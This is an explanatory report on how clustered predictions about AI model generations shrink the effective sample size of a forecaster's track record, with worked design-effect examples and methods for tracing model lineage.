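# Counting the independent evidence in AI prediction records when few model generations exist

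## What a prediction record measures and why its size can mislead

A prediction record is a list of predictions that someone fixed before the outcomes were clear, each with its result. In artificial intelligence, such records cover how future models will score on tests, how they will behave, or when they will reach some ability. People often trust a person or method about the next model because of a good record. The usual summary is the success rate, the share of predictions that came true. How much trust that rate deserves depends on how many separate chances the predictions had to fail, which can be far fewer than the number of predictions.

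The rest of this report uses an invented record in which a forecaster made 24 predictions, six on each of four generations of models. A generation is a set of models that came out around the same time and share either a base model (the product of the first, largest stage of training) or a major change of training recipe. The forecaster got 6, 6, 6 and 4 predictions right on the four generations, for a total of 22 of 24, or about 92%. This record could count as 24 trials, one for each prediction, or as four, if each generation was in effect one event that settled six predictions together.

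### How one training run settles many predictions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make a model. In pre-training, a developer trains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces the base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples, or rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check. The developer then combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat window and web access, and releases the result. A developer may release one base model as a large version, a cheap version, a version for programmers and an update some months later.

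New base models are rare because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But a forecaster can write sixty predictions about a generation as easily as six.

Suppose that six predictions each put a minimum on a coming model generation's score in a different subject, such as mathematics, programming or chemistry. All six scores depend on the same weights (the connection strengths learned in training) and on much the same data and training methods, so the predictions are not six separate pieces of evidence. If the developer has found a better way to reward correct reasoning, most of the scores probably rise, and an optimistic forecaster gets six hits for one reason. If the training run goes badly, the same forecaster may miss all six. One event that moves many outcomes is a common shock, and a group of predictions whose outcomes share causes is a cluster.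 In the example record, the predictions about each of the four generations form a cluster.

New recipes matter as well as new base models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. For the purpose of assigning legal duties, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after one large pre-training run as part of the same model. A forecaster need not adopt that rule, but it shows that a new product name may mean little.

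### Independence and the variance of an average

Two predictions are independent when learning the result of one should not change the odds that anyone gives on the other. (This takes the forecaster's general success rate as given. Otherwise every hit would raise one's opinion of the forecaster, and with it the odds on everything else in the list.)

Score each prediction 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the forecaster's long-run success rate, the share that would come true over a very large number of generations. Nobody can observe p. The 22 out of 24 is an estimate of it, and the question is how far an estimate of this kind tends to stray. For a single score, the variance is the average squared distance from p, which works out at p(1 − p); call it σ². For the average of n independent scores the variance is σ²/n, because some of the scores err upwards while others err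 downwards, and the errors partly cancel. The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical size of the miss. With 22/24 standing in for p, the standard error is about 6 percentage points if the example record holds 24 independent trials and about 14 if it holds four. (These are rough figures, since the approximation is poor for rates so near 100%.)

Errors that all point the same way do not cancel. The intracluster correlation, written ρ, expresses how strongly two outcomes in the same cluster move together, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, define it for medical researchers as a share of variance:

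ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

ρ is close to 1 when the forecaster's predictions mostly succeed on some generations and mostly fail on others, because nearly all the variance is then between generations. It is 0 when every generation has the same underlying success rate and the misses occur at random.

### Deriving the design effect

Suppose a record has G clusters with m predictions in each; in the example record, G = 4 and m = 6. The variance of a sum is the sum of its terms' variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of different terms. The covariance of two scores in the same generation is ρσ².

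So the six predictions on one generation contribute 6σ² from their own variances. They also form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, which contribute 30ρσ². The number correct in one generation therefore has variance 6σ² + 30ρσ², or 6σ²(1 + 5ρ). For any m it is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If different generations are independent of one another, the variances of the G generations simply add. Turning the total number correct into a success rate means dividing by Gm, which divides the variance by (Gm)²:

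variance of the success rate = σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (Gm)

With Gm independent predictions the variance would have been σ²/(Gm). The factor by which clustering multiplies it is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give the same variance. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above, and solving, gives:

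effective sample size = Gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The example record's effective sample size is 24 / (1 + 5ρ). At ρ = 0 the design effect is 1, and the record counts as 24 independent trials. At ρ = 1 the design effect is 6 and the effective sample size falls to four, because the first result in each generation determines the other five. (Killip and colleagues' article misprints the design effect at ρ = 1 as 1; their formula gives m.) Shared ancestry can produce the same extreme in biology. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) retells Joe Felsenstein's 1985 point that if two ancestral species each gave rise to 100 identical daughter species, measurements on all 200 amount to a sample of two.

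In the example record, ρ cannot be exactly 1, because the fourth generation split four to two. But even at ρ = 0.2, the 24 predictions are equivalent to only 12 independent ones, and at ρ = 0.5 they are equivalent to about 7. ρ is hard to estimate from so short a record, and the formula needs adjusting when clusters differ in size or are nested within larger clusters.

The derivation also assumes that generations are independent of one another. If all four generations improved because the whole industry kept adding computing power, and every prediction relied on that, then the record contains fewer than four independent trials.

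### The same correction in medicine and AI testing

Killip and colleagues work through a trial in which four physicians each recruited 32 patients. The correlation ρ is only 0.017, but the formula multiplies it by 31, which gives a design effect of 1.527. The 128 patients therefore count as 84 independent patients, and the chance of detecting the treatment's effect drops from the planned 80% to 61%.

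In AI testing, the clusters are often groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the test provides about as much evidence as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. How much grouping reduces the independent evidence therefore depends on how similar the outcomes within each group are. Miller had hundreds of passages, but a prediction record about AI models may have only four generations.

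Models can also be the members of a cluster. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models judge each software package and took a majority vote. The number of "yes" votes varied about 3.1 times as much from package to package as it would have with five independent votes, which makes ρ about 0.52 and the five votes equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. This probably overstates the problem, because some packages do contain cryptography, and five good judges would agree about those without sharing any bias.

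*Hidden Clones* (2026) avoids this difficulty by correlating whether the models were right, which is also what matters in a prediction record. Among 17 models that handle both images and text, the correlation averaged 0.67 for pairs from the same family and 0.53 for pairs from different families. A related calculation on the full correlation table found the 17 models equivalent to 2.86 independent voters. Most models get hard questions wrong whatever their origin, which explains some of both correlations, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.53 better indicates how much common descent adds. These values can't be applied directly to a forecaster's hits and misses, but they make it hard to justify ρ = 0 as the starting assumption.

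### Why more questions cannot replace more generations

The variance of the success rate can also be written as two terms:

σ²(1 − ρ) / (Gm) + σ²ρ / G

More predictions per generation shrink the first term towards zero but don't change the second, which doesn't contain m. However many questions each generation answers, the variance stays above σ²ρ/G, and the effective sample size cannot exceed G/ρ.

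| ρ | Six predictions on each of four generations | Sixty on each | No limit on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 240 | no ceiling |
| 0.1 | 16 | 34.8 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At ρ = 0.5, asking ten times as many questions about the first four generations adds about one independent trial. A fifth generation with six predictions would bring the record to 30/3.5, or about 8.6 independent trials, which is more than any number of further questions about the first four could achieve.

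Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, arrive at the same two terms for election forecasting, with elections in place of generations and states in place of questions. A US presidential election produces 56 state and district results, but a polling error in one state tends to turn up in others too. Grimmer et al. argue that using county results would not help much, because it would almost certainly raise ρ as well as the number of results. A forecaster who splits a prediction about mathematics into one about algebra and one about geometry has the same problem.

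Medical researchers meet this ceiling when they plan trials. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial meant to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, with 20 midwifery teams in each arm and no way to add more. If the researchers could assign women individually, they would need 385 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. In similar trials, ρ ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. At 0.005, the ceiling is 20/0.005 = 4,000, well above 385. At 0.07, it is about 286, so the trial could not reach an 80% chance however many women it recruited. The smallest rise it could then detect with that chance is about 12 percentage points.

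### What the effective sample size leaves out

The effective sample size measures how precisely the forecaster's success rate on similar predictions can be estimated from a record. It does not change the estimate itself, which is 22 out of 24 whether the record is worth 24 independent trials or four. It also does not account for how hard the predictions were. If all 24 had been of the form "the new generation will beat the last one on this test", someone who always expected improvement would have matched the forecaster's score without knowing anything about AI.

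A correct prediction is stronger evidence of a forecaster's insight when it is more surprising. Suppose a sceptic had already given each prediction a 95% chance of coming true. Each hit then favours the forecaster over the sceptic by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and only if the forecaster was certain of it. Twenty-four independent hits multiply to at most about 3.4. A single hit on a prediction that the sceptic gave a 5% chance can favour the forecaster by a factor of 20. A record with an effective sample size of 24 may therefore be weaker evidence of insight than one correct, bold prediction about one generation.

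A success rate also gives every prediction the same weight, regardless of its importance. Grimmer and colleagues point out that some states are easy to predict while a few large, close ones decide the presidency, so one forecaster can be more accurate than another on the average state but less accurate on who wins. In the example record, the two misses on the fourth generation might concern trivial details or the only predictions that mattered.

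## Deciding what counts as one independent trial

So far we have assumed that each generation is one cluster. A forecaster with 22 hits has a reason to count 24 trials, and a critic has a reason to count one. A list that only marks each prediction right or wrong doesn't hold enough information to settle how many trials to count, so it needs a few more columns.

### Laying out the record

Each row records one prediction and its result. The other columns give the date the forecaster finalized the prediction, the exact model that settled it, that model's base model, developer and release period, and any event that affected several rows.

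Suppose the example record concerns two invented developers, Alder and Birch. Each released one generation in early 2025 and another in early 2026, so the four generations, in order, are Alder 1, Birch 1, Alder 2 and Birch 2. Each generation consists of a large and a small model that share a base model, and the forecaster made three predictions about each model. Five of the 24 rows might look like this:

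| Row | Prediction | Fixed | Settled by | Base model | Developer | Period | Shared event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 70% on a mathematics test | Nov 2024 | Alder 1 Large | Alder 1 | Alder | Early 2025 | Test questions leaked | Correct |
| 7 | Over 70% on the same test | Nov 2024 | Birch 1 Large | Birch 1 | Birch | Early 2025 | Test questions leaked | Correct |
| 13 | Over 60% on a programming test | Nov 2025 | Alder 2 Large | Alder 2 | Alder | Early 2026 | New reward method | Correct |
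| 22 | Over 80% on a current-affairs test | Nov 2025 | Birch 2 Small | Birch 2 | Birch | Early 2026 | Newspaper archive withdrawn | Wrong |
| 23 | Over 75% on a news-summary test | Nov 2025 | Birch 2 Small | Birch 2 | Birch | Early 2026 | Newspaper archive withdrawn | Wrong |

The date of a prediction shows what the forecaster could have known. If Alder releases its large model a month before its small one, a forecaster who makes a prediction about the small model during that month is partly reporting public results.

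The base-model column takes the most work to fill in, because product names don't reliably show which models share a base. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" with the safeguards lifted in some areas, so a forecaster who predicted programming scores for both would have covered two products but only one training run. Similar names can also hide different bases. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new base" in April 2026 remarks that appear on the web page *GPT 6*, although the name suggests a modest update to GPT-5. When a developer discloses nothing, researchers can sometimes infer from the models themselves that they have a common origin.

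The model column in a prediction record may not identify exactly which model answered. Axios reports in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's answers may settle a prediction about how Fable 5 handles them. Developers also change models while keeping the same name. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) cites substantial shifts in GPT-4's results between its March and June 2023 versions, and advises researchers to note the exact version and the date of the query.

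### From one question to the whole field

The finest unit is the single question, which gives the example record 24 trials. Counting released models gives eight, with Alder 1 Large and Alder 1 Small as separate trials even though both inherit the strengths and gaps of one base model. Counting either base models or generations gives four here, but the two counts can differ. If a developer pre-trains a large and a small network separately with the same new recipe, the result is two base models and one generation. Applying a new recipe to an old base model makes two generations from one base.

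Counting each developer as one trial gives two trials and treats all of Alder's releases as a single case. This suits traits that persist across generations, such as a company's policy on which requests its models should refuse. Models from the same family do seem to share some errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared 276 pairs of models after allowing for each model's skill and each question's difficulty. Of the two pairs with the most similar errors, one was from the Phi family and the other from the Llama family, although this comparison was not planned in advance.

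The coarsest unit groups every developer's models from one period into a single trial. The example record then has two trials, early 2025 and early 2026, or only one if both belong to the same boom.

### The shared-event test

An analyst can choose among these units by taking two rows and naming an event that would have reversed both outcomes. The analyst then clusters at the level where such events happen.

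A botched pre-training run would have made the predictions for two of Alder 1 Large's scores fail together. Pre-training happens once per base model, so the two scores belong in one cluster, along with those of Alder 1 Small. The predictions for Alder 1 and Alder 2 might both have failed if the team that prepares Alder's training data had left, which argues for clustering by developer. Alder 1 and Birch 1 might both have fallen short of their predicted mathematics scores if the questions had not leaked. A chip shortage could have made other predictions from that period fail too.

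The test is about causes, so it works even when there are no misses. We can't calculate a correlation from the six predictions on Alder 1 because all of them were hits, but it is easy to see how all six could have failed together.

A determined critic can name an event for any two rows, such as an earthquake that destroys the factories making most advanced chips. So the event also needs a real chance of happening. Suppose it has probability q and turns both predictions into misses, while without it each comes true independently with probability r. Both then come true with probability (1 − q)r², and either one taken alone with probability (1 − q)r. The covariance is (1 − q)r² minus the square of (1 − q)r, and dividing it by the variance of a single outcome gives:

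ρ = qr / [1 − (1 − q)r]

With r = 0.95, ρ is about 0.02 if the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, which hardly matters in a group of six. ρ rises to 0.16 if the chance is 1 in 100, and to 0.49 if it is 1 in 20, because about half of all misses then come from the event. If a forecaster is usually right, a modest risk of a botched training run can therefore make a generation's results strongly correlated.

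Using one value of ρ per generation is a simplification, because few events affect every row equally. The leak in the example record affects only the mathematics rows, while a chip shortage could affect every row. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), gives the example of a teacher whose quality affects all the pupils in a class, but some more than others.

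The event may also be the failure of a premise behind all 24 predictions, such as the assumption that the industry's computing power will keep growing. The record counts as only one trial of such a premise.

### Drawing models in batches

Statisticians often start with how the data were generated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering standard errors on the unit of randomisation, which is whatever was drawn independently. In a reading test, passages are chosen independently and each comes with several questions, so the passage is the unit. Clustering by passage more than tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, the most extreme of Miller's examples.

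Miller's formula starts with the ordinary variance of the average score. For every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, it adds the product of their scores' deviations from the average, divided by the square of the total number of questions. These products are mostly positive when scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together. Another of Miller's examples, MGSM, puts 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages each, for 2,500 questions. Accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.88 and the variance by about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones, or nearly three for each original problem.

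Results from AI models come in batches, even though nobody draws the models at random. Alder 1, for example, brings six results. The generation therefore has the same role as the passage. Lin makes a similar point about psychological experiments on language models. In a study that compares models, 20 answers from one model are 20 observations of one subject, and analysing them as 20 subjects is a mistake called pseudoreplication.

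Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster depends on how the researcher sampled the population and, in studies of a treatment, on how people came to receive it. In their view, correlation within groups is not enough reason to cluster, though economists have often treated it as such. If a researcher draws people at random from a whole country, there is no need to cluster an average by state, however similar the people within each state are. Clustering anyway makes the margin of error too wide. In US census data on 2.6 million people, the standard error on the link between college and log earnings was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. A method that accounts for the data covering every state gave 0.0035.

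A simulation in the paper's 2017 draft shows that the standard error with clustering or the one without it can be right, depending on how the groups were chosen. The population has ten million people in 100 groups, and a treatment helps in half the groups and harms equally in the others. A researcher samples 1% of the people at random. Without clustering, the standard error is 0.007, and the 95% intervals contain the true average effect 95% of the time. With clustering, it is 0.051, and the intervals contain the true effect every time, so they are wider than necessary. But if the 100 groups had been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been correct. The researcher can't tell from the sample alone which situation holds, because it has no data on groups that weren't drawn.

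A prediction record used to judge forecasts of models that don't exist yet always has missing groups, which is the reason to cluster it. The comparison to random sampling is loose because future models are not a random draw, and the departures from randomness, such as a new method or a change of strategy, give more reason for caution.

### How the claim changes the count

Across four generations, 22 of the 24 predictions came true. That count has no margin of error, but a claim about other cases needs one. The size of that margin depends on what will be new in those cases.

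Suppose that 20% of the variance in the forecaster's results comes from differences between developers, 20% from differences between generations of the same developer, and 60% from the individual questions. Two results from the same generation then have a correlation of 0.4, and two from different generations of the same developer 0.2. With these invented figures, the record is worth a different number of independent trials for each claim:

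| Cases the claim covers | What is new in them | Predictions used | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions about the same four generations | Questions | 24 | 24 |
| Future generations from Alder and Birch | Generations, questions | 24 | 10.7 |
| Future generations from Alder alone | Generations, questions | 12 | 5.3 |
| Future generations from any developer | Developers, generations, questions | 24 | 5.7 |

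For a claim about future generations from Alder and Birch, the differences between developers drop out, because the record and the claim cover the same two companies. A quarter of the remaining 80% of the variance lies between generations, so ρ is 0.25 and the count is 24/(1 + 5 × 0.25), or 10.7. For a claim about any developer, each prediction shares its generation with five others and shares only its developer with six more. The design effect is therefore 1 + 5 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.2, and the count is 5.7. If only a few developers matter and the record covers them all, the differences between developers drop out again, as differences between states largely did in the census example.

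For a claim about a new training recipe, the number of independent trials is the number of recipe changes the forecaster has already predicted across. The example record contains only one, Alder 2's new reward method. All six predictions about Alder 2 came true, but together they count as one success at predicting across a recipe change. The other 18 predictions provide almost no further evidence of this skill.

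### When the next model shares the lineage

A defender of the record might say that shared lineage is no defect, because if Alder's next model will come from the same team, data and methods as its earlier models, success on those models is the right evidence to use.

This is correct for everything that stays the same, which is why the count rises from 5.7 to 10.7 when the claim covers only Alder and Birch. It doesn't rise to 24 because each generation involves a new training run or a new recipe, with its own chance of going wrong.

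The defence works better when the next model inherits more from the previous one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so Fable 5's programming scores were very good evidence about Mythos 5's, but poor evidence about how Mythos 5 would handle requests for help with hacking, one of the areas where their safeguards differ.

But the higher count supports only the narrower claim. Counting 10.7 trials for Alder and Birch doesn't show that a forecaster can predict AI in general. The forecaster also needs to know that the next model will continue the lineage, which a name like GPT-5.5 doesn't guarantee. When little changes between models, shared lineage makes predictions more reliable but also easier, so the forecaster earns less credit for them.

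### Units that are too fine or too coarse

A simple way to compare units is to calculate each unit's success rate and treat those rates as the data. Lin notes that this is equivalent to more elaborate models when all units contain the same number of predictions. The four generations have rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 67%. Their standard deviation is 16.7 percentage points, and dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 8.3. The usual 95% margin is the standard error times a factor that grows as the number of units shrinks, from 2.1 for 24 units to 12.7 for two.

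| Unit | Number of units | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 24 | 5.8 | ±12 |
| Released model | 8 | 8.3 | ±20 |
| Generation | 4 | 8.3 | ±27 |
| Developer | 2 | 8.3 | ±106 |
| Whole field, both periods together | 1 | none | none |

These margins are rough because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and the three standard errors just happen to be equal in this record. The pattern in the last column is general, though. Counting questions gives a margin less than half as wide as counting generations does, entirely because it assumes that results from one training run are independent. Counting developers gives a margin wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100%. Counting the whole field as one unit leaves a single rate, 92%, so nobody can estimate how much such rates vary.

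MacKinnon and colleagues describe the same two dangers in economics. Too fine a unit produces false findings, and more data makes this worse if the number of clusters stays the same. Too coarse a unit makes real effects harder to detect and can also produce some false findings. They report two common rules of thumb, which are to use the coarsest feasible unit or to use whichever unit gives the largest standard error. Neither rule works for the example record. The coarsest unit that gives any margin is the developer, but its margin of ±106 is too wide to be useful. The second rule doesn't identify a single unit, because three units tie for the largest standard error.

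Formal tests for the right level also exist, but with four generations they would rarely have the power to reject the finer unit. Anyone who kept the finer unit until a test rejected it would therefore nearly always keep it. There is also no safe minimum number of clusters. MacKinnon (2025) points out in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that the number needed depends on other features of the data. For studies with fewer than five independent models, Lin advises treating the results as a description of those models.

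That leaves the shared-event test. In the example record, the most likely shared events are training failures and successes. These happen once per generation, so the generation is the natural main unit. Anyone reporting the record should also list any developer-wide or industry-wide events that could mean even four independent trials is an overcount.

### Clusters that cross

Each generation belongs to one developer, but a developer can have generations in several periods, and a period can include several developers. Alder 1 shares a developer with Alder 2 and a period with Birch 1, so no single grouping captures both links. Clustering on each combination of developer and period doesn't solve this. In the example record, those combinations are the four generations, and using them as clusters assumes that Alder 1 has nothing in common with Alder 2 or Birch 1.

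The design effect can include both links. Each of the 24 predictions shares a generation with five others, only a developer with six, only a period with six, and neither with the remaining six. Suppose that period accounts for 10% of the variance, taken from the questions' 60%. The correlation is then 0.5 within a generation, 0.2 for a shared developer alone and 0.1 for a shared period alone:

design effect = 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.1 = 5.3

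The record is equivalent to about 4.5 independent trials (24/5.3), compared with 6.9 when only the generations count as clusters. Adding developers can raise the number of independent trials only so far, because predictions about ten more companies in the same two periods would average out the differences between developers but still cover only two periods.

Economists can estimate such a variance without assuming values for the correlations. They calculate it once with the data clustered by developer and once with the data clustered by period, then add the two results. Because this sum counts pairs that share both a developer and a period twice, they subtract the variance calculated with the data clustered by developer and period together. The method needs many developers and many periods, and with only two of each the estimate would be very unreliable.

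A shared test can also link predictions about different generations. If a forecaster uses the same mathematics test for every model, a quirk in its questions affects all of those rows. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 in which questions leading models get right on popular tests. Predictions that compare models are linked even more directly. Four models make six pairs, but a forecaster who correctly predicts that A will beat B and that B will beat C on a test must also be right that A will beat C. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows how such overlap changes the chance of error. Six independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, would have a 26% chance of producing at least one. In a simulation of four models that answered the same questions, the chance was about 19%. A row for a comparative prediction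 therefore needs to list both models in the column for what settled it, and it belongs to both models' clusters.

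## Finding out which models share a lineage

Many developers don't say what they built a model from, so the base-model column of a prediction record often starts with gaps. To fill them, an analyst has to trace each model's lineage, meaning its descent through shared weights, data or training recipe, or through training on another model's outputs. Each kind of descent leaves different traces, and an analyst who looks for only one kind of trace will count some related models as separate trials.

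### How models come to resemble each other

The most closely related models share weights. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a base model further, perhaps on conversations or code, so the new model starts with everything the old one had learned. Developers can also cut down a large model to start a smaller one, as Meta did when it made Llama 3.2-3B from Llama 3.1-8B, or average the weights of several models into a merged model with more than one parent.

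Models can share data without sharing weights. Large developers all draw on the public internet, so their models learn from many of the same texts and pick up some of the same mistakes. Alder 1 and Birch 1 in the example record are linked in this way, because leaked mathematics questions helped both.

Developers also copy each other's training methods. Once one developer shows that a new way of rewarding correct reasoning works, competitors can adopt it without sharing any weights, and their models' scores may rise in the same months.

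In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. According to *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, this can make a small model almost as good as its parent for a fraction of the cost, and OpenAI tends to call its smaller models "mini". The new model can inherit its parent's errors as well as its skills, and the two may come from different companies.

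### What developers disclose and what outsiders guess

The best evidence that models share a lineage is a plain statement from the developer. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model. Developers who publish weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also often name the parent model. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) collected partial or complete family links for 2,934 models on the site in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*. But prediction records mostly concern commercial models, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) could not consistently get even the size and architecture of those for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

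Outsiders then turn to indirect clues. The AI Futures Project used two for OpenAI's models. The first is the knowledge cutoff, the date up to which a model has information about the world. It depends on when pre-training took place, so two models with different cutoffs probably have different bases. The second is price, because larger models cost more to run.

These clues leave a lot of room for error. Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project's leading guess was that it would be GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size, with more post-training. Then Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI had instead put its effort into post-training a smaller model. By early 2026 AI Futures Project had changed its view. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as "probably different continuations of the same base model".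 According to a footnote, outsiders generally guess this, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade*, contains the same guess about GPT-5.1, but this adds little evidence if both guesses come from the same press reports.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of how well the company's base models predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka 2026) explains how it is calculated. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the scores are averaged. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, so lower is better. OpenAI tested the models on code of its own that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration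 in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, which show the measure falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

If GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base, their perplexity scores should be close together. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and steady improvement only from GPT-5.3. This is consistent with a shared base but doesn't prove one, because models with different bases can score alike. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores, although OpenAI's president called GPT-5.5 "a new base". GPT-4 and GPT-4o also have similar scores, but they use different tokenizers, which normally means separate pre-training runs. The change of tokenizer may also have distorted the comparison between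 them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text was small. A large gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have been more informative, because it would have been evidence against a shared base.

Whether these three models share a lineage greatly affects the count. Suppose a forecaster made six predictions about each model, and ρ is 0.5 within a cluster. The 18 predictions are equivalent to 5.1 independent trials if each model is its own cluster, but only 1.9 if all three belong to one. The truth may lie between the two, because GPT-5 combined OpenAI's ordinary and reasoning models, a change of recipe large enough to start a new generation on an old base. The record should include both figures because the lineage is unconfirmed.

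One name can also cover two lineages. OpenAI announced a model called o3 in December 2024 and released one in April 2025 with substantially different test scores. The organisation behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, reported that the released model was not the one it had tested in December. The AI Futures Project guesses that the first came from GPT-4o and the second from GPT-4.1. A prediction about "o3" from January 2025 could therefore be scored differently depending on which model the forecaster meant.

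### Testing the weights

When both models' weights are public, an analyst can test whether the models started from separate random weights, using methods that Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025).

The tests rely on the fact that the units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Anyone who swaps two units, along with their connections, gets a network that gives exactly the same answers. Standard training methods treat every order alike, so a copy of a model with its units shuffled is just as likely a product of training as the original. This gives the analyst a way to simulate unrelated models without training any:

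1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, comparing the first unit with the first, the second with the second, and so on.
2. Shuffle the units of one model and measure again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find where the original measurement ranks among the shuffled ones.

If the models are unrelated, the similarity for the original order ranks randomly among those for the shuffled copies. If it is higher than the similarity for all 999 shuffled copies, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme between unrelated models) is 1 in 1,000. Much smaller p-values would take a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs follow the original order. In related models they do, because fine-tuning changes the units without moving them.

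Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Twelve were fine-tunes of Llama 2 and nine had separate origins. The tests found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. The tests worked even on Llemma, a mathematical model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2-70B.

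Someone can hide a model's origin from these tests by shuffling its units after fine-tuning. A more robust version first matches units that respond alike in the two models, and it can also compare models with different architectures. On 141 unrelated pairs, its p-values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while on every related pair they were close to zero. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

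The main obstacle to using these tests for a prediction record is lack of access. Nobody outside OpenAI can run them on GPT-4o and GPT-5. The tests also define independence narrowly. Two models are independent if their initial random weights were, even if they trained on identical data or one learned from the other's outputs. Such models could easily succeed or fail together. A small p-value is therefore a good reason to put two models in one cluster, but a large one is not enough to justify separating them.

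### Building family trees from outputs

Other methods need only the text that models produce, so they work on commercial models too. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a technique that geneticists use to work out how populations are related. Geneticists compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. *PhyloLM* treats the beginning of a text as the gene and the ways a model continues it as the variants.

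They cut short openings from collections of mathematical text and programming problems and had each model continue every opening many times. They recommend 128 openings with 32 continuations each. Only the first four characters of a continuation count, because models divide text into tokens differently. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each continuation in two models, their similarity is:

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

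The sums run over all openings and continuations. S is 1 when the models continue every opening in the same proportions and 0 when they never give the same continuation. For a single opening with two possible continuations, a model that splits 80 to 20 between them has a similarity of 0.94 with one that splits 60 to 40, but only 0.35 with one that splits 10 to 90. The negative logarithm of S gives a distance, and a standard algorithm turns the table of distances into a tree.

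The resulting trees for 111 open and 45 closed models mostly matched what developers had disclosed about model families. For five Mistral models whose history is public, the tree had exactly the right branches. (Climate scientists draw up genealogies of their models too, and an analyst can convert a family tree into an effective number of models.)

The result depends on the choice of openings. Every model completes "May the force be with" the same way, so that opening can't separate any of them. Yax and colleagues also report a slight bias in the distances for closed models, where the method is most useful. The algorithm draws a tree from any table of distances, but no tree can show that a merged model has two parents. The trees also have no root, so they don't show which of two similar models came first. The biggest limitation is that the method measures resemblance, and two models may continue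 texts alike because their developers used the same data.

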